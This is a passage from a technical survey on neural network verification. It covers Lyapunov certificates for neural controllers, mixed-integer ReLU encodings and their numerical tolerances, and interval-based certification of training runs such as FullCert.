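The difficulty disappears away from 0. On [a, b] with a > 0, the worst change is b²/4 − a², which is negative when b < 2a. For example, the worst change on [0.5, 0.9] is −0.0475, so that interval passes.

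### Leaving out the resting point

The simplest remedy is to check the condition only where |x| is at least some small δ, so that a finite number of boxes suffices. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023), by Junlin Wu and colleagues, describes this as one of two common relaxations. The other allows a small tolerance in the inequality.

A proof with a hole shows that the state reaches the hole, but not that it settles at x\*. Suppose δ = 0.001 and the rule halves x when |x| is at least 0.001, doubles it when |x| is at most 0.0005, and interpolates linearly in between. Every check outside the hole succeeds, but a state that starts at 1 halves ten times and then alternates forever between about 0.00098 and 0.00052. Wu and colleagues therefore define a weaker property, ε-stability, in which the state reaches a small ball around the resting point in finite time. *Learning and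 Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) also excludes a small ball, and notes that this can give "practical stability" under further conditions but doesn't prove convergence to the resting point itself.

The shape of the hole matters too. For continuous-time systems, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, leave out the states where V is below a small level c₁. V decreases over time on the boundary of this hole, so a state that enters can't leave. In a discrete-time system, the state could jump back out across the boundary. Li and colleagues write that their theorem "essentially proves" a region of attraction, but strictly it proves only that states enter the hole.

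Mistakes in coding the hole can be serious. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) found one in Wu and colleagues' code for PVTOL, a model of a vertical take-off aircraft with six state variables. Within a box from −1 to 1, the code was meant to skip states whose largest coordinate was below 0.1 in size. It used the smallest coordinate instead, so it skipped every state with any coordinate that small. This made the hole 47% of the box's volume instead of a millionth. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code, training on this system no longer succeeded.

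Yang and colleagues state their theorem for every state in the box, but the instructions for their code describe a setting that leaves out a region around the origin, by default 0.1% of the box's width. They explain that the verifier may have numerical trouble there because V is so close to 0. In eight dimensions, this region has only 10⁻²⁴ of the box's volume, but every state that converges to the origin ends up inside it.

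Allowing a tolerance has a similar drawback. In an introductory example, Li and colleagues require V(f(x)) − V(x) < ε for a small positive ε. A machine that never moves would satisfy this condition. They describe it as simplified, and their code adds the term κV(x), with κ = 0.1 and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. This guarantees only that V falls to about 10⁻⁵, which for V = x² means |x| falls to about 0.003. Their software accepts only strict inequalities, and without a tolerance the strict inequality is false at x\*.

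### Building in the equality and simplifying first

A trained network is never exactly right. If the controller's action at x\* is even slightly off, the machine moves away and V rises from 0 to something positive, so the property is false. Yang and colleagues prevent this through the form of the controller. If φ is the network and u\* the action that keeps the machine at rest, the controller outputs:

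u(x) = φ(x) − φ(x\*) + u\*

It also cuts off any action beyond the machine's limits. At x\* the two network terms cancel, whatever the weights are. The Lyapunov function uses the same idea:

V(x) = |φ_V(x) − φ_V(x\*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x\*)‖₁

Here φ_V is a second network, R is a trainable matrix, ε is a small positive constant, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The first term is never negative and the second is positive everywhere except at x\*, so V automatically has the required signs, but the verifier still has to prove that V decreases.

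Simplifying the expression before bounding it can help with that. In the example, the simplified change −3x²/4 has an upper bound of exactly 0 on any box around 0. This proves that V never rises, but not that it falls strictly. Factoring out x² proves the strict version. It also works for some curved rules, such as f(x) = x/2 + x²/4:

V(f(x)) − V(x) = x²[(1/2 + x/4)² − 1]

For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds the bracket between −0.9375 and −0.4375. A single box is therefore enough to prove that V decreases everywhere in this range except at 0, where the factor x² gives equality.

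A neural controller rarely has such a convenient formula, but a smooth one behaves almost linearly near the resting point. *LyZNet* (2024) uses this for machines that move continuously. It approximates the motion near 0 by a matrix A, chooses a positive definite matrix Q, and solves:

PA + AᵀP = −Q

If the linear part is stable, V = xᵀPx decreases at the rate xᵀQx, apart from an error that shrinks faster than ‖x‖². In a small enough region, the error is too small to stop V from decreasing. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) uses Taylor's theorem for the same purpose, because otherwise points arbitrarily close to the resting point look like potential counterexamples. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) combines an analytic bound near the origin with a solver for the remaining states to prove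 convergence to the origin itself.

Piecewise linear functions need no approximation if the verifier splits where they bend. V = |x| bends at 0, so with a split there, a linear relaxation on [0, h] computes the change exactly as −x/2. Yang and colleagues changed their verifier to favour splits at the resting point because bounds have to be especially tight there. *Hyperlyve* (2026) checks a ReLU Lyapunov function separately on each region where it is linear. Under its assumptions, strict decrease inside every region is enough to prove convergence to the resting point, but the checking problem is co-NP-complete.

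### Splitting during training

Even with a hole, the number of boxes depends heavily on their sizes. In the example, ten boxes cover [0.001, 1] if each ends at just under twice its starting value. Boxes of equal width would have to be narrower than 0.001, so it would take about 1,000 of them. For a state with six numbers, an equal grid that fine would have about 10¹⁸ boxes for the positive values alone.

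*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes uneven splitting part of training. Its method, CT-BaB, divides the whole region of interest into boxes and treats each box as a training example. It uses linear relaxations to compute an upper bound on how badly any state in each box violates the conditions, and trains the controller and V to reduce these bounds. A second, lightly weighted loss term uses an attack to search for actual violations.

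After every epoch, CT-BaB halves each box that still fails, splitting it along the coordinate that gives the lowest loss. For the quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane and whose state has six numbers, training started with 46,336 boxes and ended with about 29 million. The final verifier, α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN's bounds with branch and bound, can then start from these boxes instead of the whole region.

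The loss also needs a term that rewards a large region of attraction. Without it, training could make V so large that almost no state had a value below the threshold ρ. The conditions would then hold vacuously, as they do for a specification that no input satisfies.

Earlier methods trained on individual counterexamples and used bounds only after training. The table compares the verification time and certified region of CT-BaB with those of Yang and colleagues' method. Region size is volume in the system's own units, so sizes are comparable only within a row. The pendulum and path-tracking rows use the easier torque limits, except where the controller receives only the angle.

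| System (state numbers) | Yang: time | Yang: region | CT-BaB: time | CT-BaB: region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 33 s | 239 | 1.8 s | 505 |
| Pendulum, angle only (4) | 94 s | 6.26 | 5.3 s | 12.2 |
| Path tracking (2) | 39 s | 18.3 | 3.0 s | 20.8 |
| Quadrotor (6) | 1.1 h | 3.29 | 49 s | 54.4 |
| Quadrotor, lidar only (8) | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

CT-BaB also succeeded on PVTOL, where the corrected earlier code had failed. On the quadrotor described by eight numbers, its region is 164 times larger but still fills only about 0.1% of the box's volume.

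Much of the speed comes from reusing the training boxes. Without them, verification of that quadrotor didn't finish in 12 hours. On some systems, training takes longer with CT-BaB than with the earlier method. For the six-number quadrotor, training and verification together took 1.51 hours with CT-BaB and 1.24 hours with the earlier method. For the eight-number version, they took 2.8 hours with CT-BaB and 9.02 hours with the earlier method.

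Shi and colleagues state the guarantee for the whole region of interest, including convergence to the resting point, and don't mention a hole or tolerance. They use a quadratic V for the larger systems. In the one-dimensional example with a quadratic V, no box containing 0 could pass, so it is unclear how the verifier handled the boxes at the resting point.

### Random disturbances and a theorem about refinement

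Random disturbances such as gusts of wind may prevent a machine from ever coming to rest. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, therefore certify a different property for systems with continuous random noise. They bound the probability that the state reaches a goal region before it enters an unsafe one. Their certificate V must satisfy four conditions:

- V is at least 0 everywhere.
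- V is at most 1 at every permitted starting state.
- V is at least β at every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal and unsafe regions, the expected rate of change of V is below 0.

The probability of success is then at least 1 − 1/β, because a non-negative quantity that starts at 1 or less and falls on average has at most a 1/β chance of ever reaching β. Setting β = 20 therefore gives a probability of at least 95%.

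For a single state number with drift f(x) and noise of size g(x), the expected rate of change is:

f(x)V′(x) + ½g(x)²V″(x)

At a minimum of V, the slope V′ is 0 and the curvature V″ can't be negative, so the rate can't be below 0. The goal region therefore has to contain any minimum that lies among the safe states. The last condition doesn't apply inside the goal, so such a minimum doesn't violate it.

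Kong and colleagues divide the state space into cells, compute interval bounds for every condition on every cell, and use the sum of the possible violations as the training loss. If the loss is exactly zero, the certificate is valid. Conversely, by their refinement theorem, if a network satisfies all the conditions strictly, and the bounds are sound and become exact as the cells shrink, then its loss tends to zero as the largest cell shrinks to a point.

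The proof depends on slack in the strict inequalities. The conditions apply on closed, bounded sets and every function involved is continuous, so the inequalities hold with some minimum slack above zero. Once the errors in the bounds are smaller than this slack, every cell passes. The loss is then exactly zero after finitely many splits, provided the safety margin built into the loss is small enough.

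A condition that holds with equality has no such margin. In the halving example, the box at 0 contributes h²/4 to the loss. This also tends to zero but never reaches it, and a small positive loss proves nothing. The theorem also doesn't establish how many cells are necessary or whether training will find a suitable network.

The method needed 607 cells for a two-dimensional benchmark, compared with 92,911 for the best earlier method. The earlier method ran out of memory in three dimensions, while the new one handled five, using 342,208 cells and almost 32 hours of computation. When Kong and colleagues trained the controller and certificate together, they certified a 95% success probability for four systems, including a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which took about 23 hours.

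These guarantees end when the state reaches the goal, so they don't show that it stays there or remains safe afterwards. The goal can also be large. In the pendulum verification benchmark, it includes any angle within 90 degrees of upright, as long as the pendulum isn't moving too fast.

For larger systems, Kong and colleagues replace the cells with random samples and adjust only the network's last layer. With a million samples, this took 94 seconds in ten dimensions. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the conditions fail on at most 0.013% of states, weighted by how often the sampling picks them. This bound does not show where any violations are, and the success probability is proven only if there are none.

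## Exact ReLU encodings, loose constants and solver tolerances

An exact encoding avoids the looseness of intervals and linear relaxations by giving each ReLU a variable s that must be 0 or 1. But a mixed-integer solver starts by letting every s take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a loose bound. It then tightens the bound by fixing the variables one after another. The looseness of the first bound depends largely on a constant in the encoding, usually written M. This constant also determines how much a tiny numerical error in s can affect the result.

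### The big-M encoding

For a ReLU with input u and output z, the constraints are:

z ≥ u, z ≥ 0, z ≤ u + M(1 − s), z ≤ Ms

As in the earlier exact encoding, s = 1 forces z = u, which requires u ≥ 0, and s = 0 forces z = 0, which requires u ≤ 0. The encoding is therefore exact as long as u always lies between −M and M.

A value of M that is too small makes the encoding unsound. Suppose M = 1 but some inputs produce u = 3. Then s = 1 requires both z = 3 and z ≤ 1, and s = 0 requires both z = 0 and z ≥ 3. The encoding therefore excludes these inputs, and the solver may "prove" a property that fails on them. A large M is safer. *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, from the manual for the widely used commercial solver Gurobi, describes M as a coefficient "larger than any reasonable value" of the quantity it limits. According to *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU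 neural networks* (2026), big-M is still the most widely used encoding of ReLU networks.

### How M sets the first bound

When s can be fractional, z is largest where its two upper limits meet. Setting u + M(1 − s) equal to Ms gives s = (u + M)/(2M), and so:

z ≤ (u + M)/2

At u = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxed output can reach M/2, which is 0.5 for M = 1 and 500 for M = 1,000.

The choice of M changes the first bound on the output of the earlier network for the larger of two numbers, y + ReLU(x − y) with x and y in [0, 1]. M = 1 is large enough and gives 1.5, the same as the triangle relaxation, while M = 1,000 gives 501. Fixing s lowers both bounds to 1, because the output is y when s = 0 and x when s = 1, and neither can exceed 1.

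Each unstable ReLU can be on or off, so 50 of them have about 10¹⁵ combinations. A solver avoids most of these by pruning, or abandoning a partly fixed branch as soon as its relaxed bound proves the property there. With M = 1,000, a single unfixed neuron can prevent pruning. If time runs out, the solver returns its best bound so far, which is valid but may be trivial.

Loose constants slow proofs more than they slow the search for attacks. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* tested this on a small dataset of flower measurements, where an attacker could replace eight training examples. Tighter constants made the proven bound converge faster but had little effect on the best attack the solver found.

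### Separate limits for each neuron

The cheapest improvement is to replace M with a lower limit L and an upper limit U for each neuron's input, as in the encoding of the first example network:

z ≤ u − L(1 − s), z ≤ Us

Eliminating s as before gives z ≤ U(u − L)/(U − L), the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. Using separate limits helps most when they differ in size. With L = −1 and U = 1,000, the relaxed output at u = 0 is at most 0.999, while a single M of 1,000 allows 500. If L ≥ 0 or U ≤ 0, the neuron can't switch, so the solver can fix s before it starts, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* notes for neurons that are always on.

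Interval arithmetic can supply L and U with little computation, but the bounds loosen with depth because these constants typically grow exponentially with the number of layers, as Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) found in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, compared the interval bound on the margin with the smallest margin they found by sampling. In 16 of the 90 problems in a standard MNIST benchmark, the gap between the two was at least 200,000 times the size of the sampled margin.

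Bound tightening replaces these limits with better ones before the main search. For each neuron, it finds the smallest and largest input u that the constraints on the rest of the network allow. For example, if h is in [−1, 1], z = ReLU(h), and a neuron in the next layer has input u = z − h, interval arithmetic gives z in [0, 1] and u in [−1, 2]. The constraints include z ≥ h, which gives u ≥ 0, and the relaxed upper limit z ≤ (h + 1)/2, which gives u ≤ (1 − h)/2 ≤ 1. The new range, [0, 1], is exact. Because u is never negative, the second neuron's ReLU always outputs u and needs no binary variable.

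According to *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), this takes one minimization and one maximization per neuron, or 1,000 problems for ten layers of 50 neurons. To keep the work manageable, most programs let s be fractional here too, which makes the problems linear. Requiring s to be an integer gives tighter limits, but Plate and colleagues report that the extra work quickly outweighs the time it saves later.

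They measured the benefit on 1,080 small networks, with 1 to 10 hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons, trained to imitate three standard test functions. The solver had 300 seconds to find each network's minimum. Linear bound tightening reduced the distance between L and U to about 54% of its value under interval bounds on average, and in the last layer of one ten-layer network it reduced the constants by roughly a factor of 100. The share of neurons that can't switch rose by 5.5 percentage points. On problems that the solver finished both with and without tightening, tightening cut the time to 57% of the original. But the number of problems solved within the limit barely changed, so tightening mostly sped up problems that the solver could already finish.

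When solving two optimization problems per quantity is too much, one pair of problems can bound several quantities at once. In *Exact Certification*, the constants with the largest effect limit the trained model's logits on the test points, and tightening one of them can be about as hard as solving the original problem. The remedy is to add an input variable that ranges over a set containing all the test points. The smallest and largest logits over this set are valid limits for every test point. For a test set of 20, this reduces 40 problems to 2, but makes the limits for individual points somewhat wider.

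Designers can also change the network, though this doesn't help someone who has to verify a network as it is. Plate and colleagues describe earlier work that added a training penalty on neurons whose lower and upper limits have opposite signs, and the resulting networks were faster to verify. Another option is to clip every ReLU at a fixed maximum, which slows the growth of the constants but needs a second binary variable per neuron.

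### Stronger formulations

Even perfect values of L and U leave some looseness, because the big-M constraints relate z only to the sum u and not to the individual inputs. Consider ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs in [−1, 1], so that L = −2 and U = 2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 the true output is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow 1. The following constraint removes the error at this point:

z ≤ x₂ + 1

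It is valid because z is either 0 or x₁ + x₂, and neither can exceed x₂ + 1.

A neuron with n inputs can need as many as 2ⁿ constraints of this kind. Plate and colleagues describe a 2020 formulation that instead adds continuous variables to give the tightest possible relaxation of each neuron. In its designers' experiments, it was not significantly faster than big-M, because the larger problem takes longer to solve at every branch. Later formulations divide a neuron's inputs into groups, and the number of groups determines the trade-off between problem size and tightness. Their designers found them faster in some applications.

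### Products of two variables

When a verifier encodes a training step, the weights vary as well as the neurons' outputs, so the constraints contain products of two unknowns. The standard relaxation of a product c = ab is a McCormick envelope. If a lies in [a₁, a₂] and b in [b₁, b₂], it consists of four linear constraints:

c ≥ a₁b + b₁a − a₁b₁

c ≥ a₂b + b₂a − a₂b₂

c ≤ a₁b + b₂a − a₁b₂

c ≤ a₂b + b₁a − a₂b₁

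Each constraint comes from multiplying two quantities of known sign. For example, a − a₁ and b − b₁ can't be negative, so their product can't be either, and multiplying it out gives the first constraint.

The envelope preserves some of the dependence between c and its factors, which interval arithmetic ignores. With a in [0, 1] and b in [1, 2], interval arithmetic bounds ab − a by [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. The first constraint becomes c ≥ a and the fourth becomes c ≤ a + b − 1, so c − a lies between 0 and b − 1. Since b ≤ 2, this gives the exact range, [0, 1].

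For other expressions the error can be large. It is greatest in the middle of the two ranges, where it equals:

(a₂ − a₁)(b₂ − b₁)/4

Suppose a neuron's output a lies in [0, 4] and a weight b lies in [0.9, 1.1]. The relaxed product then differs from ab by at most 0.2. If loose bounds from earlier steps have widened the weight's range to [−9, 11], the error can reach 20. For example, at a = 2 and b = 1, the relaxation allows any product from −18 to 22.

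Splitting a range in half halves the largest error in each part. A product relaxed this way never becomes exact over a range of positive width, so the solver stops when the remaining error is below a tolerance. A ReLU, by contrast, becomes exact after one split. Sosnin and colleagues computed the ranges for their envelopes with interval arithmetic and called optimization-based tightening a promising next step.

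### When 0.00001 counts as zero

Solvers compute with rounded numbers, so they have to accept solutions that satisfy the constraints only approximately. By default, Gurobi accepts a value for an integer variable if it is within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number, and treats a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by at most 10⁻⁶. These tolerances don't scale with the size of the numbers in the problem.

Gurobi's manual gives the example of a quantity limited to at most 10⁶y, where y is 0 or 1. The value y = 0.0000099999 counts as 0 but lets the quantity reach 9.999. Similarly, in the ReLU encoding, M = 1,000,000 and s = 0.00001 allow z = 10 even when u is negative and the neuron should be off. The solver does not need to branch on s further, because s already counts as an integer.

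For the network that computes max(x, y), whose true maximum is 1, the results would be:

| M | Bound before branching | "Exact" maximum a solver could accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.00001 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 1.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,001 | 11 |

A modern solver would probably correct such a small example before starting, because it can compute the range of x − y itself. Gurobi describes its software as quite good at this, but the software can't always recover everything the modeller knows.

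The error here makes the network look worse than it is, and a verifier can catch it by running the network on the supposed counterexample. The last row of the table corresponds to x = y = 1, where the network outputs 1, not 11. This shows that the counterexample is false, but it doesn't prove that no real one exists.

### Other ways to limit the error

Gurobi warns that tightening the tolerance often takes a lot of time and has limited success. It instead recommends a setting that makes the solver look for solutions that remain nearly valid when every binary variable is rounded to 0 or 1. This setting slows the solver modestly and doesn't always work.

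Indicator constraints avoid M. The user states the rules "if s = 0, then z ≤ 0" and "if s = 1, then z ≤ u", and the solver enforces them by branching. A special ordered set (SOS) does the same without s. The user writes u as z − v, with z and v non-negative, and the set requires at least one of them to be zero. According to Gurobi's manual, both methods can give more accurate solutions but often take longer. One reason they take longer is that, without M, the relaxed problem has no upper limit on z until the solver branches or derives one.

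Rescaling changes the units of the variables so that the numbers in the problem have similar sizes. The manual recommends keeping the coefficients within six orders of magnitude. It also warns against hiding a large coefficient in a chain of constraints with smaller ones. If six constraints, each with a factor of 10, replace a factor of a million, a violation of 10⁻⁶ at one end of the chain can still become an error of 1 at the other.

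Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. Plate and colleagues chose these numbers to minimize the total size of the weights and biases. In one ten-layer network, this reduced the hidden layers' constants about as much as bound tightening did. When they combined the two methods, the constants no longer clearly grew exponentially.

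Smaller constants obtained this way don't tighten the output bound, just as scaling the weights doesn't in interval training. The next layer's larger weights cancel the reduction, and in Plate and colleagues' example the interval limits on the output did not change. The error from s also stays the same fraction of the neuron's range.

### Wrong answers from a complete verifier

Large constants can also lead to false proofs, which are a more dangerous error. If a variable can be as large as 10¹⁰ and the tolerance is 10⁻⁶, the solver has to be accurate to about 16 digits, which is the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. Gurobi's manual warns that rounding may then lead the solver to reject the true optimum as infeasible. A verifier of this type treats infeasibility as a proof, so wrongly rejecting the only counterexamples would produce a false certificate.

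The manual demonstrates such a failure on a linear program with 975 constraints and 2,172 variables. A script multiplied or divided the variables' units by random factors, which doesn't change the problem mathematically. With factors of up to 1,000, the solver found the original optimal value. With factors of up to 10⁷, it still found that value but needed about 16 times as many iterations as on the original problem, and it warned that its solution violated the unscaled constraints by as much as 839,220. With factors of up to 10⁸, it stopped after a hundredth of a second and reported that the problem was "infeasible or unbounded". The manual attributes this to fixed tolerances and the changed geometry of the problem, not to a bug.

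A complete verifier's guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but real networks and verifiers use floating-point numbers. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) designed networks to exploit the rounding errors, and the robustness that a complete verifier computed for these networks was radically different from their true robustness. The result doesn't show how often ordinary networks cause wrong answers, but a user can't assume that a network from an untrusted supplier wasn't designed this way.

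One response is to avoid the solver by using a sound verifier based on bound propagation, which doesn't have this weakness, although rounding in the deployed network remains a separate problem. Another is to include rounding in the mixed-integer encoding, and Murray cites a verifier of this kind that is meant to be sound for floating-point networks.

A checker can also verify the solver's bounds afterwards. Each relaxed bound comes with multipliers, which are non-negative weights for adding up the constraints. In the max(x, y) example with M = 1, adding half of z ≤ x − y + 1 − s to half of z ≤ s gives z ≤ (x − y + 1)/2, so the output is at most 1.5. If the solver returns 0.499 and 0.501 instead of two halves, the same sum gives a slightly looser but still valid bound of 1.501. The checker can repeat this calculation for every branch, rounding each result in the safe direction. With M = 1,000,000,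 the same error in the multipliers would add 1,000 to the bound.

Testing verifiers on problems with known answers can reveal mistakes that comparing them with one another might miss. The organisers of the verification competition have settled some disagreements caused by tolerances by majority vote, according to Troxell and colleagues, who instead built 225 problems in which the network is robust by construction. Several of the five verifiers they tested wrongly reported some of these networks as not robust, and Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the errors to numerical tolerances. One group of problems used a perturbation radius just below the largest at which the network is robust, in some cases 99.9% of it. The verifiers answered between 19 and 27 of the 31 problems in this group correctly, with timeouts among the other results. (A mixed-integer program computed the exact radius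 too, so these labels are only as reliable as its solver.)

Troxell and colleagues also tested radii just above the limit, where the network is not robust. One popular verifier falsely certified some of these cases because of a bug in how it handled "or" conditions on the outputs. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

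## Bounding a training run with intervals

The least compute-intensive way to certify a training run is to replace every number in it with an interval and carry the intervals through each training step. FullCert does this, and so does the fastest version of Abstract Gradient Training, the framework of Sosnin and colleagues. The bounds are correct in exact arithmetic, but the parameter intervals can never shrink and often grow exponentially.

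### One certified training step

Each feature x of the training data starts as an interval from x − ε to x + ε. The weights start as single numbers, because their initial values are fixed, but they become intervals after the first update. From then on, the forward pass multiplies interval weights by interval inputs.

Take a network with two weights that computes ŷ = v × ReLU(wx). Suppose that earlier steps have left w and v in [0.9, 1.1], that x also lies in [0.9, 1.1], and that the target is 2. With the loss ½(ŷ − 2)² and a step size of 0.1, the next step is:

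- Forward pass: wx lies in [0.81, 1.21]. ReLU leaves it unchanged, so ŷ lies in [0.729, 1.331].
- Loss gradient: the slope of the loss with respect to ŷ is ŷ − 2, which lies in [−1.271, −0.669].
- Backward pass: the gradient for w is (ŷ − 2) × v × x, which lies in [−1.538, −0.542].
- Update: the new w is the old w minus 0.1 times its gradient, which lies in [0.954, 1.254].

The interval for w is now 50% wider than before, but its true range has narrowed slightly to [1.003, 1.191], even if w, v and x can vary independently. The interval widened mainly because of the gradient, whose interval is more than three times as wide as its true range because v and x each appear twice, once inside ŷ and once outside it. If the ReLU's input could have either sign, its slope could be anything from 0 to 1, and the gradient interval would also have to include 0.

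For classification, Lorenz and colleagues replace the squared loss with cross-entropy and use the stable bounds described earlier. For whole layers they use a formula that needs only ordinary matrix products. If the matrices A and B have centres m and radii r, the product AB has:

centre = m_A m_B

radius = (|m_A| + r_A) r_B + r_A |m_B|

This gives slightly looser bounds than checking all four products of the endpoints. For wx, it gives [0.79, 1.21] instead of [0.81, 1.21]. In theory, interval operations take at most about four times as long as ordinary ones, but Sosnin and colleagues found that whole training runs usually took less than twice as long. FullCert's software is less optimised and took 7.6 seconds to train a small network that PyTorch, a standard library, trained in 0.5 seconds.

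### Why the intervals never shrink

The update subtracts the gradient from the parameter, and interval subtraction adds radii. With step size λ:

new radius = old radius + λ × gradient radius

Neither term can be negative, so no data can ever make the interval narrower.

A model with a single parameter θ and a single data point x shows how bad this can get. The loss is ½(θ − x)², so the gradient is θ − x and training moves θ toward x. Let x be 1 with an uncertainty of 0.01 either way, let θ start at 0, and let the step size be 0.1:

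θ ← θ − 0.1(θ − x)

After t steps, θ equals (1 − 0.9ᵗ)x, so its true radius is 0.01(1 − 0.9ᵗ), which never exceeds 0.01. If the interval for θ has radius r, the interval for the gradient has radius r + 0.01, and the update gives θ a new radius of r + 0.1(r + 0.01). After t steps, the interval radius is:

0.01(1.1ᵗ − 1)

| Steps | True radius | Interval radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
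| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.0159 |
| 50 | 0.0099 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 138 |

The limits overflow single precision after about 980 steps. The bound becomes trivial long before it becomes numerically unstable, but both failures come from the same subtraction, in which θ appears twice, as x does in x − x.

The interval keeps growing even if the data becomes certain again. Suppose x is uncertain only in the first step and exactly 1 afterwards. In real training, the effect of the initial disturbance on θ shrinks to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ after 100 steps. The interval radius still grows by 10% per step and reaches 12.5, because the gradient depends on θ, which is already an interval.

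Rewriting the update before bounding it removes the problem:

θ ← 0.9θ + 0.1x

Now θ appears only once, and the new radius is 0.9r + 0.1 × 0.01, which is the true radius. Either form computes the same numbers in ordinary training, but this one keeps the bound below 0.01 at every step.

The same trick is less effective with several parameters. For example, a linear model might have three input features, where each feature has a mean square of 1 and each pair has a mean product of 0.8. With squared loss and a step size of 0.1, each new parameter is 0.9 times its old value, minus 0.08 times each of the other two, plus a term that depends on the labels. Ordinary training converges, but the interval radius grows by a factor of 0.9 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 1.06 at every step because of the wrapping effect. In a deep network, the gradient also contains products of weights and depends on which ReLUs are active,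 so the update has no such simple formula to rewrite.

### FullCert's convergence argument

Lorenz and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons why certified training fails to converge. Some permitted dataset might make ordinary training diverge, or the bounds might be too loose. With an exact certifier, only the first could occur, so certified training would converge exactly when ordinary gradient descent converges on every permitted dataset.

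To study the looseness, they adapt a standard convergence proof that tracks the squared distance between the current parameter θ and the optimum θ\*. If g is the gradient, one step changes this distance by:

−2λ(θ − θ\*)g + λ²g²

The second term comes from the finite step size, and it stays bounded if the gradients are bounded and the step size decreases. The first term has to be negative, so (θ − θ\*)g has to be positive. This is always true for a single parameter value and a convex loss, since the slope is positive above the optimum and negative below it.

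With intervals, the product is certain to be positive only while the parameter interval and the interval of possible optima don't overlap. Once they overlap, θ − θ\* can have either sign, and so can the gradient. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the algorithm starts to diverge at this point. Neural controllers had a similar problem, where a box containing the resting point could never pass.

In the one-parameter example, the possible optima are the values of x, from 0.99 to 1.01. Both ends of the parameter interval move up toward this range until step 23, when the upper end reaches 0.991 and the two intervals overlap. The lower end, at 0.832, then starts to fall. By step 50 the parameter interval is [−0.17, 2.16], and its worst point is farther from the optimum than the starting value of 0 was. The interval widens from the first step, so the looseness begins before the overlap, but the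 worst case keeps improving until then.

The argument is a proof sketch for full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step. It assumes bounded gradients, a step size that decreases but never reaches zero, and a single optimum with no other points of zero gradient. Neural networks don't usually have a single optimum, so the analysis explains how certified training can fail but doesn't guarantee when it will succeed.

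A decreasing step size doesn't prevent the growth either. In the one-parameter example, a step size of 1/t at step t gives an interval radius of 0.01t. The radius is 1 after 100 steps, which is much smaller than 138, but it still grows without limit. The same happens with any step sizes below 1 that are large enough in total to bring θ to the optimum from any starting point, because their sum is infinite.

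### What FullCert certified

FullCert's guarantees cover small changes to the test input as well as to the training data, so the final check runs an interval input through the interval weights. Lorenz and colleagues tested it mainly on Two-Moons, a synthetic dataset in which the two classes form interleaving half-circles. They trained two-layer networks on 1,000 points, with ten random starting points for each perturbation radius:

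| ε | Mean certified accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.001 | 82.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 71.5 | 11.2 |
| 0.1 | 36.7 | 14.8 |

At larger radii, some runs failed to converge, which lowered the mean and increased the spread. Lorenz and colleagues think the cause is probably one of the effects in their convergence analysis. The certified accuracy in the last row is lower than the roughly 50% that a model would have if it always predicted the same class, whatever happened to the data.

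A harder test was distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens, using 9,831 MNIST training images. Training from scratch at ε = 0.0001 gave a certified accuracy of 60%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a single brightness step is 39 times as large as this radius. In the same set of experiments, the three-layer network reached 75% on Two-Moons at ε = 0.001.

Lorenz and colleagues trained networks on 100 unperturbed examples until they reached various accuracies, before continuing with certified training. Better starting networks reached higher final certified accuracy. This fits the theory, since starting closer to the optimum leaves the intervals less time to grow. But the gain from certified training shrank as the starting network improved, and it disappeared once the network was at its final optimum. Pretraining this way depends on having some data that nobody could have altered.

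### Small steps or few steps

Lorenz and colleagues draw two pieces of advice from their analysis: use few steps, and make the steps small so that the parameter interval doesn't reach the optimum too early. These conflict, because smaller steps mean that training needs more of them. Their own experiment with different learning rates (another name for step sizes), at ε = 0.01 on Two-Moons, gives little support to small steps:

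| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy (%) | 71 | 71 | 75 | 74 | 72 |

They attribute the higher figures to faster convergence, which leaves fewer steps in which errors can accumulate. The one-parameter example supports this explanation. To bring the centre of the interval at least 90% of the way from 0 to the optimum takes:

| Step size | Steps | Interval radius |
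|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 | 0.089 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.041 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.010 |

Smaller steps each add less width, but they add more in total. With a step size of 1, θ reaches x in one step and the bound is exact. This doesn't justify making steps as large as possible in general, because training a real network with very large steps may not work at all.

The differences in the experiment, at most 4 points, are also too small to settle the matter, since the standard deviation between random starting points at the same radius was 11.2 points. The same caution applies to the results for network size. Certified accuracy was 71.5% with 10 neurons per layer, 79.0% with 30 and 63.0% with 40. Lorenz and colleagues interpret this as a benefit from larger models that looser bounds eventually cancel.

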